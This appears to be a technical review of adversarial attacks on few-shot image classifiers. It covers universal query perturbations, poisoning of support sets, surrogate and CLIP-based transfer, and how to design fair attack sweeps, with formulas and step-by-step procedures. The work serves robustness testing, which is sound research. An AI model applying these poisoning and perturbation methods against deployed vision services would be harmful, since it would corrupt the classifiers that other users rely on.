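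Standard surrogates also transferred well to closely related models, such as from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201, so a robust surrogate helps most when the target's design is unknown. The robust models had been trained against perturbations of only ε = 2, an eighth of the size allowed in the transfer test, and models trained against larger perturbations may behave differently. The study also used only one attack, which averaged 47.9% in the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, far below the best attack.

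### When the encoder stays the same and the classes change

If two few-shot classifiers use the same encoder, they share their features exactly. For a prototypical network, the gradient of the loss for a query image *q* of class *y* is

$$\nabla_q L = 2\,J^{\top}\Big(\sum_j p_j c_j - c_y\Big),$$

where $c_j$ are the class means, $p_j$ the probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes, and $J$ the matrix of how each feature responds to each pixel. The term in brackets points away from the correct class's mean and towards the probability-weighted average of all the means. A new task changes the bracket but leaves $J$ alone. The attacker therefore already knows how to move the features, and lacks only the direction that will do harm in a task they haven't seen.

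A universal perturbation has to work for images of any class, so the attacker doesn't need to know the classes in advance. Hu and colleagues added a single perturbation of this kind to every query image, and designed it for an attacker who doesn't have the encoder's training images.

Hu and colleagues began with an older method, GAP, which trains a generator network to turn a random vector into a perturbation that raises the loss of a fixed classifier. GAP's original paper reported an average attack success rate (ASR) of 89.43% on three ordinary classifiers. In 5-way 1-shot tasks, its ASR was 47.71% on the Baseline model, which trains a new linear layer for each task, and 66.47% on ANIL, which adjusts its last layer with a few gradient steps. In 5-way 5-shot tasks, the figures were 40.94% and 64.23%. GAP couldn't attack prototypical networks because they have no fixed classifier.

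Hu and colleagues blame two shifts. In task shift, the attacker optimises the perturbation against one classifier, but each later task builds its own classifier, with a different number of classes and examples. In semantic shift, the later tasks use different classes and kinds of image from those the encoder learned from.

Their evidence for task shift is weaker than it looks. They found that the ASR fell when they reduced the number of classes per task from 64 to 5. But the error rate of random guessing also falls, from 98.4% to 80%, so the ASR would drop even if the perturbation always removed all useful information. The same effect exaggerates GAP's decline. On ANIL, GAP's ASR of 66.47% is 83% of the 80% error rate of random guessing, so it had already destroyed most of the classifier's accuracy. The fall on Baseline is too large to explain this way, though GAP's original victims also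 had different architectures.

### Building the perturbation from practice tasks

A year earlier, in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) had introduced AdvEncoder, an attack that doesn't need a classifier. It trains a generator to push each perturbed image's feature vector away from that of the clean image. The training also rewards changes to fine texture, since neural networks rely heavily on texture, and penalises large perturbations. Using CIFAR-10 as the attacker's practice data, they tested it on 14 kinds of encoder that had learned mostly from unlabelled images. In one set of results, the ASR ranged from 57% to 94% when the later task also used CIFAR-10, but from 30% to 72% when it used STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes. The ASR fell for all 14 encoders, and chance levels can't explain the drop because both tasks have ten classes,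 so this is clearer evidence that a change of images affects the attack's success.

Hu and colleagues instead train the generator on few-shot tasks. The attacker can draw these proxy tasks from any available labelled dataset, here CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs. Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw a 5-way 1-shot task from the proxy dataset.
2. Run the clean support images through the encoder. With one image per class, each prototype is simply that image's feature vector.
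3. Add the current perturbation δ to the query images and compare each one with the prototypes by cosine similarity.
4. Adjust the generator so that the classifier's loss on these query images rises.

The classifier's probabilities and the loss that the generator minimises are

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(f(x+\delta),\, c_k))}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f(x+\delta),\, c_j))}, \qquad L_{\text{fool}} = -\log H(p, \tilde y),$$

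where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the probabilities and the label $\tilde y$. Minimising $L_{\text{fool}}$ makes $H$ as large as possible. The logarithm reduces the reward for raising a loss that is already high. The label is smoothed, which means that a little of its weight goes to the other classes, so the generator depends less on the proxy dataset's own labels.

The proxy tasks only have to resemble the later tasks roughly in their numbers of classes and examples. Hu and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, attacking Baseline with a ResNet-12 encoder trained on miniImageNet:

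| Classifier or loss used to train the generator | ASR, 5-way 1-shot | ASR, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder's original 64-class classifier | 65.07% | 61.73% |
| A linear classifier trained on each proxy task | 70.87% | 68.87% |
| The same, with tasks from the encoder's own training images | 76.75% | 74.67% |
| Prototypes on proxy tasks | 80.04% | 77.69% |
| Prototypes, with the logarithm in the loss | 80.72% | 78.35% |
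| Prototypes, with the logarithm and smoothed labels | 81.56% | 79.00% |

The third row shows that training the attack on the encoder's training images helps, but it is only a check, because a real attacker doesn't have those images. The largest gain available to a real attacker, about 9 points, comes from replacing the trained linear classifier with prototypes. Hu and colleagues argue that when an encoder is given unfamiliar images, its features drift towards those of its training images, which helps the attacker, and that training a classifier on proxy labels undoes the drift. They illustrate this with a diagram but don't measure it. A simpler possible explanation is that a linear classifier trained on five images varies a lot from task to task, and the generator fitted some of that variation.

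The paper reports that its method beats others by 16.49 points in 1-shot tasks, but that figure is the difference between the first and last rows of this table, so it measures improvement over the method's own starting point. The best earlier method, AdvEncoder, reached 76.68% on the same model, so the gain over it is about 5 points. The starting point was already 17 points above GAP's 47.71%, with the same classifier and proxy data. That 17-point gain must come from a different generator and loss, since neither shift had been addressed yet.

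Another of their experiments suggests that the proxy tasks may not matter much. When they trained the generator with a plain cosine-similarity loss on the encoder's features, it reached 79.32% in 1-shot tasks, only about 2 points below the full method.

### Reading the results across six learners

Hu and colleagues tested six few-shot methods, each with two encoders. These are the 5-way 1-shot results for models trained on miniImageNet, with CIFAR-FS as the proxy dataset and ε = 10:

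| Few-shot method | How it classifies | AdvEncoder, ResNet-12 | Hu and colleagues, ResNet-12 | Hu and colleagues, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | New linear layer | 76.7% | 81.6% | 71.6% |
| Baseline++ | New layer that uses cosine similarity | 57.4% | 58.9% | 74.7% |
| ANIL | Last layer adjusted by gradient steps | 68.5% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| R2D2 | Linear classifier solved by formula | 59.1% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
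| Prototypical network | Nearest class mean | 66.6% | 69.0% | 60.0% |
| DN4 | Matching of local image features | 72.9% | 73.3% | 67.7% |

The 5-shot results for Hu and colleagues' method differ from these by less than 5 points. Their method beats AdvEncoder on all six learners, by margins ranging from half a point on DN4 to 11 points on R2D2. No learner is consistently the safest; Baseline++, for example, does best with one encoder and worst with the other.

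Only Baseline with ResNet-12 reaches the 80% ASR expected from guessing. The prototypical network with ResNet-18 has an ASR of 60%, so if the rate counts every misclassified image, the network still classifies 40% of the images correctly, twice the chance level.

Hu and colleagues define ASR too loosely to tell whether it counts images that the classifier already got wrong. They also don't report clean accuracies or results for random noise of the same size. Suppose the prototypical network was right 75% of the time before the attack. An ASR of 60% then means a relative drop in accuracy of 47% if all errors count, but about 60% if ASR is the share of previously correct images that became misclassified. Lower ASRs are even harder to interpret. A large share of GAP's 40.94% in 5-shot tasks could be errors that Baseline would have made without the attack.

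The choice of proxy data can matter as much as the choice of learner. When Hu and colleagues took proxy tasks from miniImageNet instead of CIFAR-FS, the attack success rate on the prototypical network with ResNet-18 rose from 60% to 76%. On Baseline with ResNet-12, the proxy data made little difference, with success rates of 80.0% for traffic signs, 81.2% for bird photographs and 76.3% for handwritten characters. An attacker without suitable photographs could therefore still do well against some models.

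The perturbation also worked on later tasks with quite different images. With miniImageNet as the proxy, it reached 76.4% on 1-shot tasks of handwritten characters, compared with 20.1% for GAP.

The six learners have separately trained encoders, and Hu and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each learner and each ResNet. Their results therefore do not show whether a perturbation computed on Baseline would fool a prototypical network, or whether one computed on ResNet-12 would fool ResNet-18.

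### Choosing surrogates when encoders are public

CLIP encoders provide some evidence on that missing step. CLIP trains an image encoder together with a text encoder, so that a picture and its caption get similar feature vectors. Many versions are public, with different architectures and training data. An attacker may know that a service uses CLIP without knowing which version.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, built universal perturbations for this situation. They looked for one perturbation, with ε = 12, that makes the feature vector of a perturbed image as unlike that of the clean image as possible, averaged over several surrogate encoders:

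$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big).$$

This objective needs no labels or classes, and it works even when the encoders produce feature vectors of different lengths. It closely resembles the cosine-similarity loss that came within about 2 points of Hu and colleagues' full method, so it should work for few-shot tasks too.

Using every surrogate at every step would be slow. Huang and colleagues assembled sets of 16, 32 and 64 encoders and used only 4, 8 or 16 of them at a time. To choose them, they gave each encoder *i* the score

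$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of how similar its clean and perturbed features still are, $n_i$ is how often it has been chosen, and *n* is the total number of choices so far. The first term favours encoders that the perturbation doesn't yet fool, and the second favours those rarely tried. After 100 choices, an encoder chosen 25 times gets a bonus of 0.61 from the second term, and one chosen 4 times gets 1.52. Huang and colleagues report that this selection rule isn't the main reason for the attack's success.

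The resulting perturbations fooled CLIP encoders outside the surrogate set, as well as larger systems that use CLIP to caption images or answer questions about them. They worked better than earlier universal perturbations, and they succeeded more often when the set contained more encoders. Huang and colleagues tested classifiers that match images to text descriptions, so their results don't cover classifiers built from a support set. The results also cover only perturbed queries, and perturbed support sets have so far transferred less well between models.

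The right surrogate for testing a few-shot service depends on what an attacker could find out. If the encoder is public, the tester should use that exact encoder, practise on tasks from unrelated images, and treat the result as close to a white-box attack. If an attacker could learn only the encoder's family, the tester should compute the perturbation on many members of that family but leave out the one the service uses, because including it would make this a white-box test again. If the service's encoder has had adversarial training, the surrogates should include robust models too. Huang and colleagues have released a collection of their perturbations, so a tester can begin by adding those to query images and comparing accuracy before and after.

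## Testing a perturbed support set on new tasks and at different attack strengths

A user of a perturbed support set may combine the attacked class with classes the attacker didn't anticipate, and will submit query images the attacker has never seen. The attack is only useful if the perturbed images still work under these conditions. Tan and colleagues designed their attack to meet this requirement and tested it on new tasks, on new support images and at three strengths.

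### How the attack works

The attacker has the classifier's weights and picks one class, say kingfishers, with five support images that stay the same throughout. The PGD version of the attack works as follows.

1. Add random noise, within the budget, to all five kingfisher images.
2. Draw four other classes at random, with five clean support images of each.
3. Draw new query images of all five classes.
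4. Build the classifier from the perturbed kingfisher images and the clean images of the other classes, run the query images through it and compute the loss.
5. Change the five kingfisher images in the direction that raises the loss, and pull them back inside the budget. Return to step 2.

Because the task changes every round, the attack aims at the average loss over all the tasks that could contain kingfishers:

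$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{T,\,q} \; L\big(h((S_y + \delta) \cup S_T,\; q),\; y\big).$$

Here $S_y$ holds the five support images of the attacked class *y*, *T* is a random choice of four other classes with support images $S_T$, and *q* is a random query image of class *y*. Each round gives a noisy estimate of the gradient of this average. A change that harms the classification of kingfishers only when herons are in the task is reinforced mainly in the rounds that include herons, which are about a fifth of the rounds on miniImageNet. Changes build up over the rounds if they do harm whichever other classes are in the task.

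Anyone reimplementing the attack has to decide which query images count towards the loss. Tan and colleagues include queries from all five classes in their notation for the classifier's input, but their stated goal concerns only the attacked class, as in the formula above. Counting queries from the other classes would also reward the attack for causing herons to be misclassified as kingfishers.

They attacked the prototypical network, RelationNet and CAN on miniImageNet and CUB. To save computing time, they chose 10 of the 20 test classes in miniImageNet and 25 of the 50 in CUB, and made 50 sets of perturbations for each class. That gives 500 perturbed support sets on miniImageNet and 1,250 on CUB for every classifier and attack setting.

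### Why the other classes matter so little

For a prototypical network, it is possible to work out how much the attack depends on the other classes. Take a query image *q* of the attacked class, and let $p_y$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the attacked class's mean is

$$\nabla_{c_y} L = 2\,(1 - p_y)\,\big(c_y - f(q)\big).$$

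This always points directly away from the query image's feature vector. The other classes affect only the factor $1 - p_y$, which weights each query image. A kingfisher photograph that the classifier recognises with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.1, and one recognised with 30% confidence gets 0.7. Replacing herons with owls changes these weights but not the direction in which each photograph pushes the mean.

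So a perturbation that drives the kingfisher mean away from kingfishers in general should do harm in nearly any task. Redrawing the query images probably matters more here than redrawing the other classes, since an attack computed on a fixed handful of queries would push the mean away from those particular photographs. RelationNet and CAN have no such simple formula. CAN, for instance, adjusts its features to each pair of class and query image. Tan and colleagues report no comparison with an attack that kept the other classes fixed, so we don't know how much redrawing them contributes for any of the three classifiers.

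One of their measurements fits this account. They perturbed five images of a class, then used four as its support set and the fifth as a query. On miniImageNet, the prototypical network put the fifth image in the attacked class 99.9% of the time after a PGD attack, compared with 67.9% for clean images. The attack had evidently moved all five images to the same wrong place in the embedding space. RelationNet's figure rose only from 69.7% to 73.6%, so its perturbed images may work in some less uniform way.

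### Fixed support images and new ones

In the first test, Tan and colleagues put the already perturbed support images into new tasks, where the other classes and the query images were newly drawn. They call the attack success rates "exceptionally high". They give the rates only as bar charts, which show that the perturbed images still worked across all three classifiers and both datasets, with little variation in the results.

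In the second test, they added the stored perturbations to new support images of the attacked class. Success was lower and varied more. They point out that they had optimised the perturbations for the first test, not the second.

The gradient shows why that matters. To move the class mean, PGD has to change pixels, and the effect of a pixel change on the features depends on the image. Writing $J(x_i)$ for the matrix of how each feature of support image $x_i$ responds to each pixel, the gradient for that image is

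$$\nabla_{x_i} L = \frac{2}{N}\,(1 - p_y)\,J(x_i)^{\top}\big(c_y - f(q)\big).$$

$J(x_i)$ does not depend on anything that changes from task to task. In the first test, the five matrices therefore stay the same, and the perturbed images produce exactly the same class mean in every new task. In the second test, each perturbation is added to a different photograph, which has a different matrix. A pattern that exploited the edge of one kingfisher's wing may fall on water in the next photograph. Some of the effect survives because the encoder responds to certain patterns wherever they appear, but the attack was not designed to favour those patterns.

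The second test therefore gives a lower limit on what an attacker could do. An attacker who wanted a pattern that works on any kingfisher photograph would also redraw the support images of the attacked class in every round and optimise a single perturbation for all of them. Hu and colleagues succeeded using the same perturbation on every query image, which suggests that this could work, but Tan and colleagues did not try it.

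The first test also has a weakness: Tan and colleagues describe drawing new classes and query images for it, but don't describe reserving any that the attack had never used. In miniImageNet, each attacked class has 19 possible companions, so most combinations in the test are new, but the attack has probably already used the classes themselves. The overlap in query images could be larger. CUB has about 59 photographs per species. If the attack drew 15 kingfisher queries a round for 100 rounds, it would use each remaining photograph about 28 times, compared with two or three times for each photograph in a miniImageNet class. Oldewage and colleagues' attack, computed on one fixed set of queries, did noticeably less harm on unseen ones. Redrawing the queries each round should make that gap smaller, but measuring the remaining gap would require reserved images.

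### What happened when the attack got weaker

Tan and colleagues repeated both tests at three settings of PGD and three of their Carlini-Wagner variant.

| Setting | PGD | Carlini-Wagner variant |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | ε = 12 | κ = 0.1, step size 50 |
| Middle | ε = 6 | κ = 0, step size 50 |
| Weakest | ε = 3 | κ = 0, step size 25 |

With fixed support images, the classifiers were about as vulnerable to the weaker attacks as to the strongest. With new support images, attack success fell more clearly as the attack weakened. PGD did better than the Carlini-Wagner variant in both tests on all three classifiers.

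The difference between the two tests could come from saturation. Attack success rate measures only whether the classifier gets an image wrong, not by how much. Suppose a typical kingfisher photograph lies 10 units from the nearest other class mean, so the attack succeeds once the kingfisher mean is more than 10 units from the photograph. Suppose also that a perturbation with ε = 12 moves the kingfisher mean by 60 units when added to the original images and by 12 units when added to new ones, and that the shift shrinks in proportion to ε.

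| ε | Shift with original images | Attack succeeds? | Shift with new images | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | yes | 12 | yes |
| 6 | 30 | yes | 6 | no |
| 3 | 15 | yes | 3 | no |

Both shifts fall by three quarters, but only one crosses the threshold. Real photographs scatter around their class mean, so real success rates would fall gradually instead of all at once. If this explanation is right, the sweep stopped too early to find the budget at which fixed support images stop working, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 3 out of 255 still has more than enough budget.

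### What "strength" mixes together

The PGD sweep seems to change more than the budget, because Tan and colleagues give a single step size for all three budgets, apparently 12.75 on the 0 to 255 scale. When ε = 6, a pixel value can move only within a range 12 wide, so a step of 12.75 takes it from anywhere in that range to one end or the other, depending on the sign of the latest gradient. The same happens at ε = 3.

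In those two settings, the final value of each pixel depends on the sign of the last gradient, which comes from a single randomly drawn task. Earlier rounds affect only the point at which the attack computes that gradient, so redrawing tasks provides little of the intended averaging over them. At ε = 12, a pixel needs up to two steps to cross the 24-wide range, so earlier gradients have slightly more influence. Reducing ε in this sweep therefore also changed how the attack searches, which could explain some of the lost success with new support images.

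The fixed support images still worked strikingly well. If one task's gradient is enough, the harmful direction must be nearly the same in every task, as the formula for the prototypical network suggests. The paper does not state the number of rounds, which might have helped to settle this.

The Carlini-Wagner settings are even harder to interpret. The strongest and middle settings differ in the margin κ but share a step size, while the weakest keeps the middle setting's κ and halves the step size. The variant multiplies the raw gradient by the step size instead of taking its sign, so a step size of 50 moves the pixels much further on a classifier with large gradients than on one with small gradients. κ is also hard to compare across classifiers, because it is measured in each classifier's own scores.

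These differences also make it unsafe to conclude that PGD is the better attack. PGD keeps pushing until it has used its budget. The Carlini-Wagner variant stops pushing once another class leads the attacked class by κ in the current task. After that, only the size penalty acts, and it shrinks the perturbation. At κ = 0, the class mean ends up close to the point where the classifier starts to make mistakes, so the classifier may be right again in a new task where the other classes are farther away. Tan and colleagues did not limit the variant's perturbations to an ε by clipping, and they did not report the perturbations' sizes. If the variant's perturbations were smaller than PGD's, PGD may have won simply by changing the images more.

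### Confidence margins on ordinary classifiers

Researchers have studied for much longer how κ affects transfer between ordinary classifiers. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the share of perturbed images that transferred rose linearly from κ = 0 and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. They needed κ = 40 against a network trained with defensive distillation, in which a network learns from another network's output probabilities.

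Increasing the margin κ improves transfer only up to a point. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also tested a distilled network, using 9,000 perturbed images of handwritten digits at each value of κ. Transfer success peaked at κ = 50 and usually fell at higher values, because the attack increasingly failed even on the undefended network used to compute the perturbations.

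Results on larger networks were less encouraging. With 18 ImageNet models, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that raising κ improved transfer only slightly, and that a basic iterative attack much like PGD transferred far better. *TREND* (2020) got more transfer by raising κ from 0 to 30, but the perturbations also grew in Euclidean length and in their largest pixel change, so part of the benefit credited to confidence could be due to size.

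*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested this on commercial image recognition services run by Amazon and Baidu, using four surrogates. It concluded that κ neither predicts transfer well nor increases it much. With a fixed number of iterations, many images never reached a high κ, so tests at high κ covered fewer images. Another measure of confidence, which the study calls SIK, tracked transfer almost linearly, so the problem seems to be partly how κ measures confidence.

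PGD's better results on few-shot classifiers fit this history. The sweep over κ adds little to it, because Tan and colleagues compared only κ = 0 and κ = 0.1 and also changed the step size.

### How many iterations to run

Advice on how many iterations an attack should use has changed over the years. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) ran a basic iterative attack for 1 to 10 iterations at ε = 16. As the number of iterations rose, the attack succeeded less often on other models, while the momentum version's success rate stayed high. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* also found that attacks with fewer iterations usually transferred better.

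*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) disputed this. Researchers often set the step size to ε divided by the number of iterations, so adding iterations makes every step smaller. With the step size held constant, more iterations improved transfer, and with enough of them the iterative attack transferred better than the single large step.

Later work mostly supports running attacks for longer. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks on models whose internals the attacker can't see, most kinds of transfer attack reached about their best at 50 iterations and then levelled off. Attacks with momentum did best at around 10, because accumulated gradients interfere with later steps. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers test such attacks, advises running each one until its success rate levels off and comparing attacks at equal computing time. It adds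 that more iterations don't always help, and that an attacker can't know in advance when to stop.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues still shows the old pattern, with the single-step attack succeeding more often (30.3%) than the basic iterative attack (27.7%), averaged over all 13 models and defences. But the iterative attack ran for only ten iterations, each a tenth of the budget, which is the setup that *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* criticised. The result is a reason to be wary of using ten small steps, but it is little evidence about attacks that use a hundred.

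Each extra iteration of Tan and colleagues' attack also brings in a new task. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) offers the closest parallel. In its experiments, attacks that accumulate gradients gained nothing from running longer, but its own method kept improving because further iterations introduced more varied surrogates. Drawing new tasks might help a support attack in the same way, provided the steps are small enough for the perturbation to retain what earlier tasks contributed.

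Another option is to average the gradient over several randomly drawn tasks before each step. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) used similar averaging to attack classifiers with randomised defences. Averaging over five random runs instead of one substantially improved transfer to every target, but going from five to ten added little and took much longer. Five tasks per step would be a sensible starting point for a support attack, though the best number may differ when the randomness comes from the choice of classes.

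### Running a better sweep

A tester should change one setting at a time and tie the step size to the budget. Oldewage and colleagues' choice of 100 steps, each 3% of ε, lets a pixel value cross its whole permitted range with room to spare, and still lets many tasks influence the result. These five comparisons would answer most of what the published sweep leaves open:

| Question | What to change | What to keep the same |
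|---|---|---|
| How small can the perturbation be? | ε = 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 | Number of steps, step size as a share of ε |
| Has the attack run long enough? | 10, 50, 100 and 300 steps | ε and step size |
| Does redrawing tasks help? | One fixed task, or 1, 5 or 10 new tasks per step | ε and total computing time |
| Does the margin matter apart from size? | κ | Euclidean length of the perturbation |
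| Can one pattern work on any support image? | Fixed or redrawn support images of the attacked class during the attack | ε and number of steps |

The smallest useful budget is 1, because image files store whole numbers. At each budget, random noise of the same size provides a control.

For the fourth comparison, *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) offers a way to run the Carlini-Wagner attack at several values of κ, group the results by Euclidean length, and compare success within each group. The same grouping allows a fair comparison with PGD, ideally a version that caps Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel. The tester should keep all pixel values between 0 and 255 and choose values of κ to suit the spread of each classifier's scores.

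The tester must keep some classes and query images out of the attack. On miniImageNet, the tester could use 10 of the 19 other classes in the attack and keep 9 for testing, which allows 126 different sets of four classes. The tester could also reserve half the images of the attacked class as queries.

The precision of the average success rate depends mainly on how many classes are attacked. If success rates differ between classes with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about ±11 points with 10 classes and ±6 with 25. Making more perturbation sets for the same classes barely narrows it. Two separate averages with intervals this wide would not reveal a small fall in success from ε = 12 to ε = 3, but the tester can detect it by attacking the same support images at every budget and computing the fall for each class.

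Since success rates saturate, the tester should also record how far each query image ends up on the wrong side of the decision boundary. For a prototypical network, this is the squared distance to the attacked class's mean minus the squared distance to the nearest other mean. This difference keeps changing after the success rate reaches 100%, so the tester could use it to check whether a weaker attack on fixed support images is really as effective as a stronger one.

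## Testing a perturbed support set on a different model

Perturbed support images can keep working in new tasks as long as the classifier stays the same. But someone who posts such images online may not know which classifier will learn from them, and then has to rely on transfer from a surrogate. Perturbed query images often transfer between models. An attack on support images that targeted the learning step lost most of its effect on a different encoder when half of the support images were clean, although Oldewage and colleagues had expected it to transfer well because the surrogate and target shared that step. An attack that needed much less computation did about as well.

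### Two ways to perturb a support set

Oldewage and colleagues call their main attack adversarial support poisoning. It uses PGD to perturb the support images, backpropagating the loss on one fixed set of query images through the step in which the learner builds its classifier. It perturbs all the support images jointly, so each perturbation depends on the others.

For a prototypical network, a query image *q* of class *y* pushes on the mean of every class *k* through the gradient

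$$\nabla_{c_k} L = 2\,(\mathbb{1}[k=y] - p_k)\,(c_k - f(q)),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The joint attack therefore moves each class mean away from its own query images and towards those of other classes. In Simple CNAPS, the learner used in the experiments, the attack can also work through the FiLM values.

The cheaper attack, called the swap attack, never computes a gradient through the learning step:

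1. Build a classifier from clean support images.
2. Use PGD to perturb each query image on its own, as in an ordinary query attack.
3. Put the perturbed query images into a support set, with their correct labels.

Suppose step 2 gives a photograph of a kingfisher the features of a heron. As a query image, the photograph causes one mistake, but as a support image labelled "kingfisher", it pulls the kingfisher mean towards the herons. The perturbations are not coordinated, though, so they may move the features of different images in different directions. If PGD moves the features of five kingfisher photographs by 10 units each in the same direction, their mean also moves 10 units. If it moves them in five directions at right angles to one another, the mean moves only about 4.5 units.

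### When the surrogate is also the target

In the white-box test, Oldewage and colleagues perturbed 20% of the support images in every class, with ε = 0.05 (6.4 or 12.8 on the 0 to 255 scale). They measured accuracy on query images that the attack had not used. These are six of their ten datasets:

| Dataset | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
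| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 13.5% | 51.8% |
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

The joint attack did more damage on all ten datasets, usually by a wide margin. The swap attack was unusually effective on CIFAR-100, where it caused a relative drop in accuracy of 53%, compared with between 5% and 34% on the other nine. Most of the transfer tests use CIFAR-100, so the gap between the two attacks before transfer is smaller in those tests than it would be on the other datasets.

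### Changing the encoder

For the transfer tests on CIFAR-100, the surrogate was Simple CNAPS with a ResNet-18 encoder, A, and its FiLM layers switched on. Both targets were also Simple CNAPS. One used encoder A with FiLM switched off. The other used encoder B, a second ResNet-18 trained on the same data under similar conditions but without FiLM. With ε = 0.3, Oldewage and colleagues found these accuracies:

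| Model | Support images perturbed | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate: A with FiLM | All | 54.2% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| A without FiLM | All | 50.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| B without FiLM | All | 39.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| Surrogate: A with FiLM | Half | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| A without FiLM | Half | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| B without FiLM | Half | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

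Perturbing only half the images or changing the encoder does little on its own to protect the classifier. On the surrogate, halving the number of perturbed images makes almost no difference to the joint attack. With every image perturbed, the relative drop is 94% on the surrogate and still 74% on encoder B. With both changes, it is only 28%.

The results for encoder A without FiLM help explain this. Its other weights are the same as the surrogate's, and perturbing every support image still ruins its accuracy, so the perturbations must still change the features of the images that carry them. Yet with half the images perturbed, accuracy is 32.7% instead of 3.6%. On the surrogate, the perturbed half can probably distort the features of the clean half, and of the query images, by changing the FiLM values. Without FiLM this can't happen, and the clean images keep each class mean closer to its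 unperturbed position. If this is right, much of the joint attack's strength on the surrogate comes from a mechanism that many few-shot classifiers don't have.

Oldewage and colleagues also tried ε = 1.0 with every support image perturbed, which cut accuracy on encoder B from 38.6% to 4.9%. A perturbation that large, at least half the pixel range, is easily visible. Random noise of the same size might do similar damage, but the experiments don't test this. Both concerns apply to some extent at ε = 0.3 too, where each pixel value can change by up to 38 or 77.

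### A weak attack that transfers better

On ImageNet, the surrogate was encoder A without FiLM, and the targets were encoder A with FiLM and encoder B without it. Oldewage and colleagues don't state what share of the support images they perturbed.

| ε | Model | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Surrogate: A without FiLM | 52.1% | 20.1% | 46.3% |
| 0.3 | A with FiLM | 55.8% | 31.5% | 28.7% |
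| 0.3 | B without FiLM | 43.6% | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| 0.1 | Surrogate: A without FiLM | 54.1% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| 0.1 | A with FiLM | 58.1% | 46.2% | 41.1% |
| 0.1 | B without FiLM | 45.7% | 41.8% | 35.7% |

The swap attack barely affects the surrogate but does more damage than the joint attack to both targets, at both budgets. The confidence intervals are below one percentage point, so these differences of 3 to 6 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone who compared the attacks on the surrogate would choose the joint attack, which is weaker against the targets.

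Unexpectedly, the swap attack does less harm to the surrogate, the model on which the attacker computed it, than to the other models. At ε = 0.3, its relative drop is 11% on the surrogate, 26% on encoder B and 49% on encoder A with FiLM. The last figure may be high because the perturbed images can also disturb the FiLM values, but that doesn't explain the drop on encoder B, which has no FiLM values. The paper doesn't explain why the drop is smallest on the surrogate. Repeating the test with random noise of the same size would show whether encoder B is simply more sensitive to any damage to its support images.

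The joint attack also did more harm to the surrogate at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 0.3. Every perturbation allowed by the smaller budget is also allowed by the larger one, so the best attack at ε = 0.3 should be at least as strong. PGD probably failed to find it, perhaps because the step size grew with the budget and made the search too coarse. A tester should therefore check that the attack has stopped improving on the surrogate before blaming weak results on poor transfer. The paper reports 50 steps for this experiment in one place and 100 in another, so anyone repeating it should try both.

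### Mismatch or overfitting

Oldewage and colleagues consider two explanations for why the joint attack transfers poorly. The first is a mismatch between models, in which two encoders may arrange the same images differently, so a change that moves a class mean across a boundary in one model doesn't do so in the other. The second is overfitting, in which the attack exploits details of the surrogate or the particular support set that don't carry over.

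This table gives the results on encoder B for three of the four remedies they tried, with the relative drop in brackets. The results are for CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.3, with half the support images perturbed unless stated otherwise.

| Remedy | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 28.9% (28%) | 29.9% (25%) |
| Relabelling to match the target | 43.9% | 19.2% (56%) | 21.4% (51%) |
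| Shuffling clean images | 41.3% | 30.0% (27%) | 31.0% (25%) |
| Shuffling, with 20% perturbed | 55.1% | 51.7% (6%) | 48.4% (12%) |
| Dropout of FiLM by block | 42.3% | 29.7% (30%) | 31.5% (26%) |
| Dropout of FiLM by layer | 38.3% | 26.5% (31%) | 30.5% (20%) |
| Gaussian dropout of FiLM | 39.0% | 27.1% (31%) | 29.9% (23%) |

Relabelling addresses the mismatch. The attacker classifies the support images with the target and gives the surrogate the predicted labels instead of the true ones. If the target classifies one of the wrens as a magpie, the surrogate receives that photograph labelled as a magpie. The surrogate's classes then match the target's more closely, although its encoder stays the same. Relabelling doubled the relative drop for both attacks, which is good evidence that the mismatch accounts for part of the problem.

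This remedy also requires more access than the others. A few-shot classifier can't label anything until it has learned the classes from a support set, so the attacker needs a working version of the target that has already learned these classes, and then a chance to replace its support images. This is possible if a service lets users query it and later refreshes its examples from a public source. An attacker who posts images for unknown users to download couldn't use this remedy.

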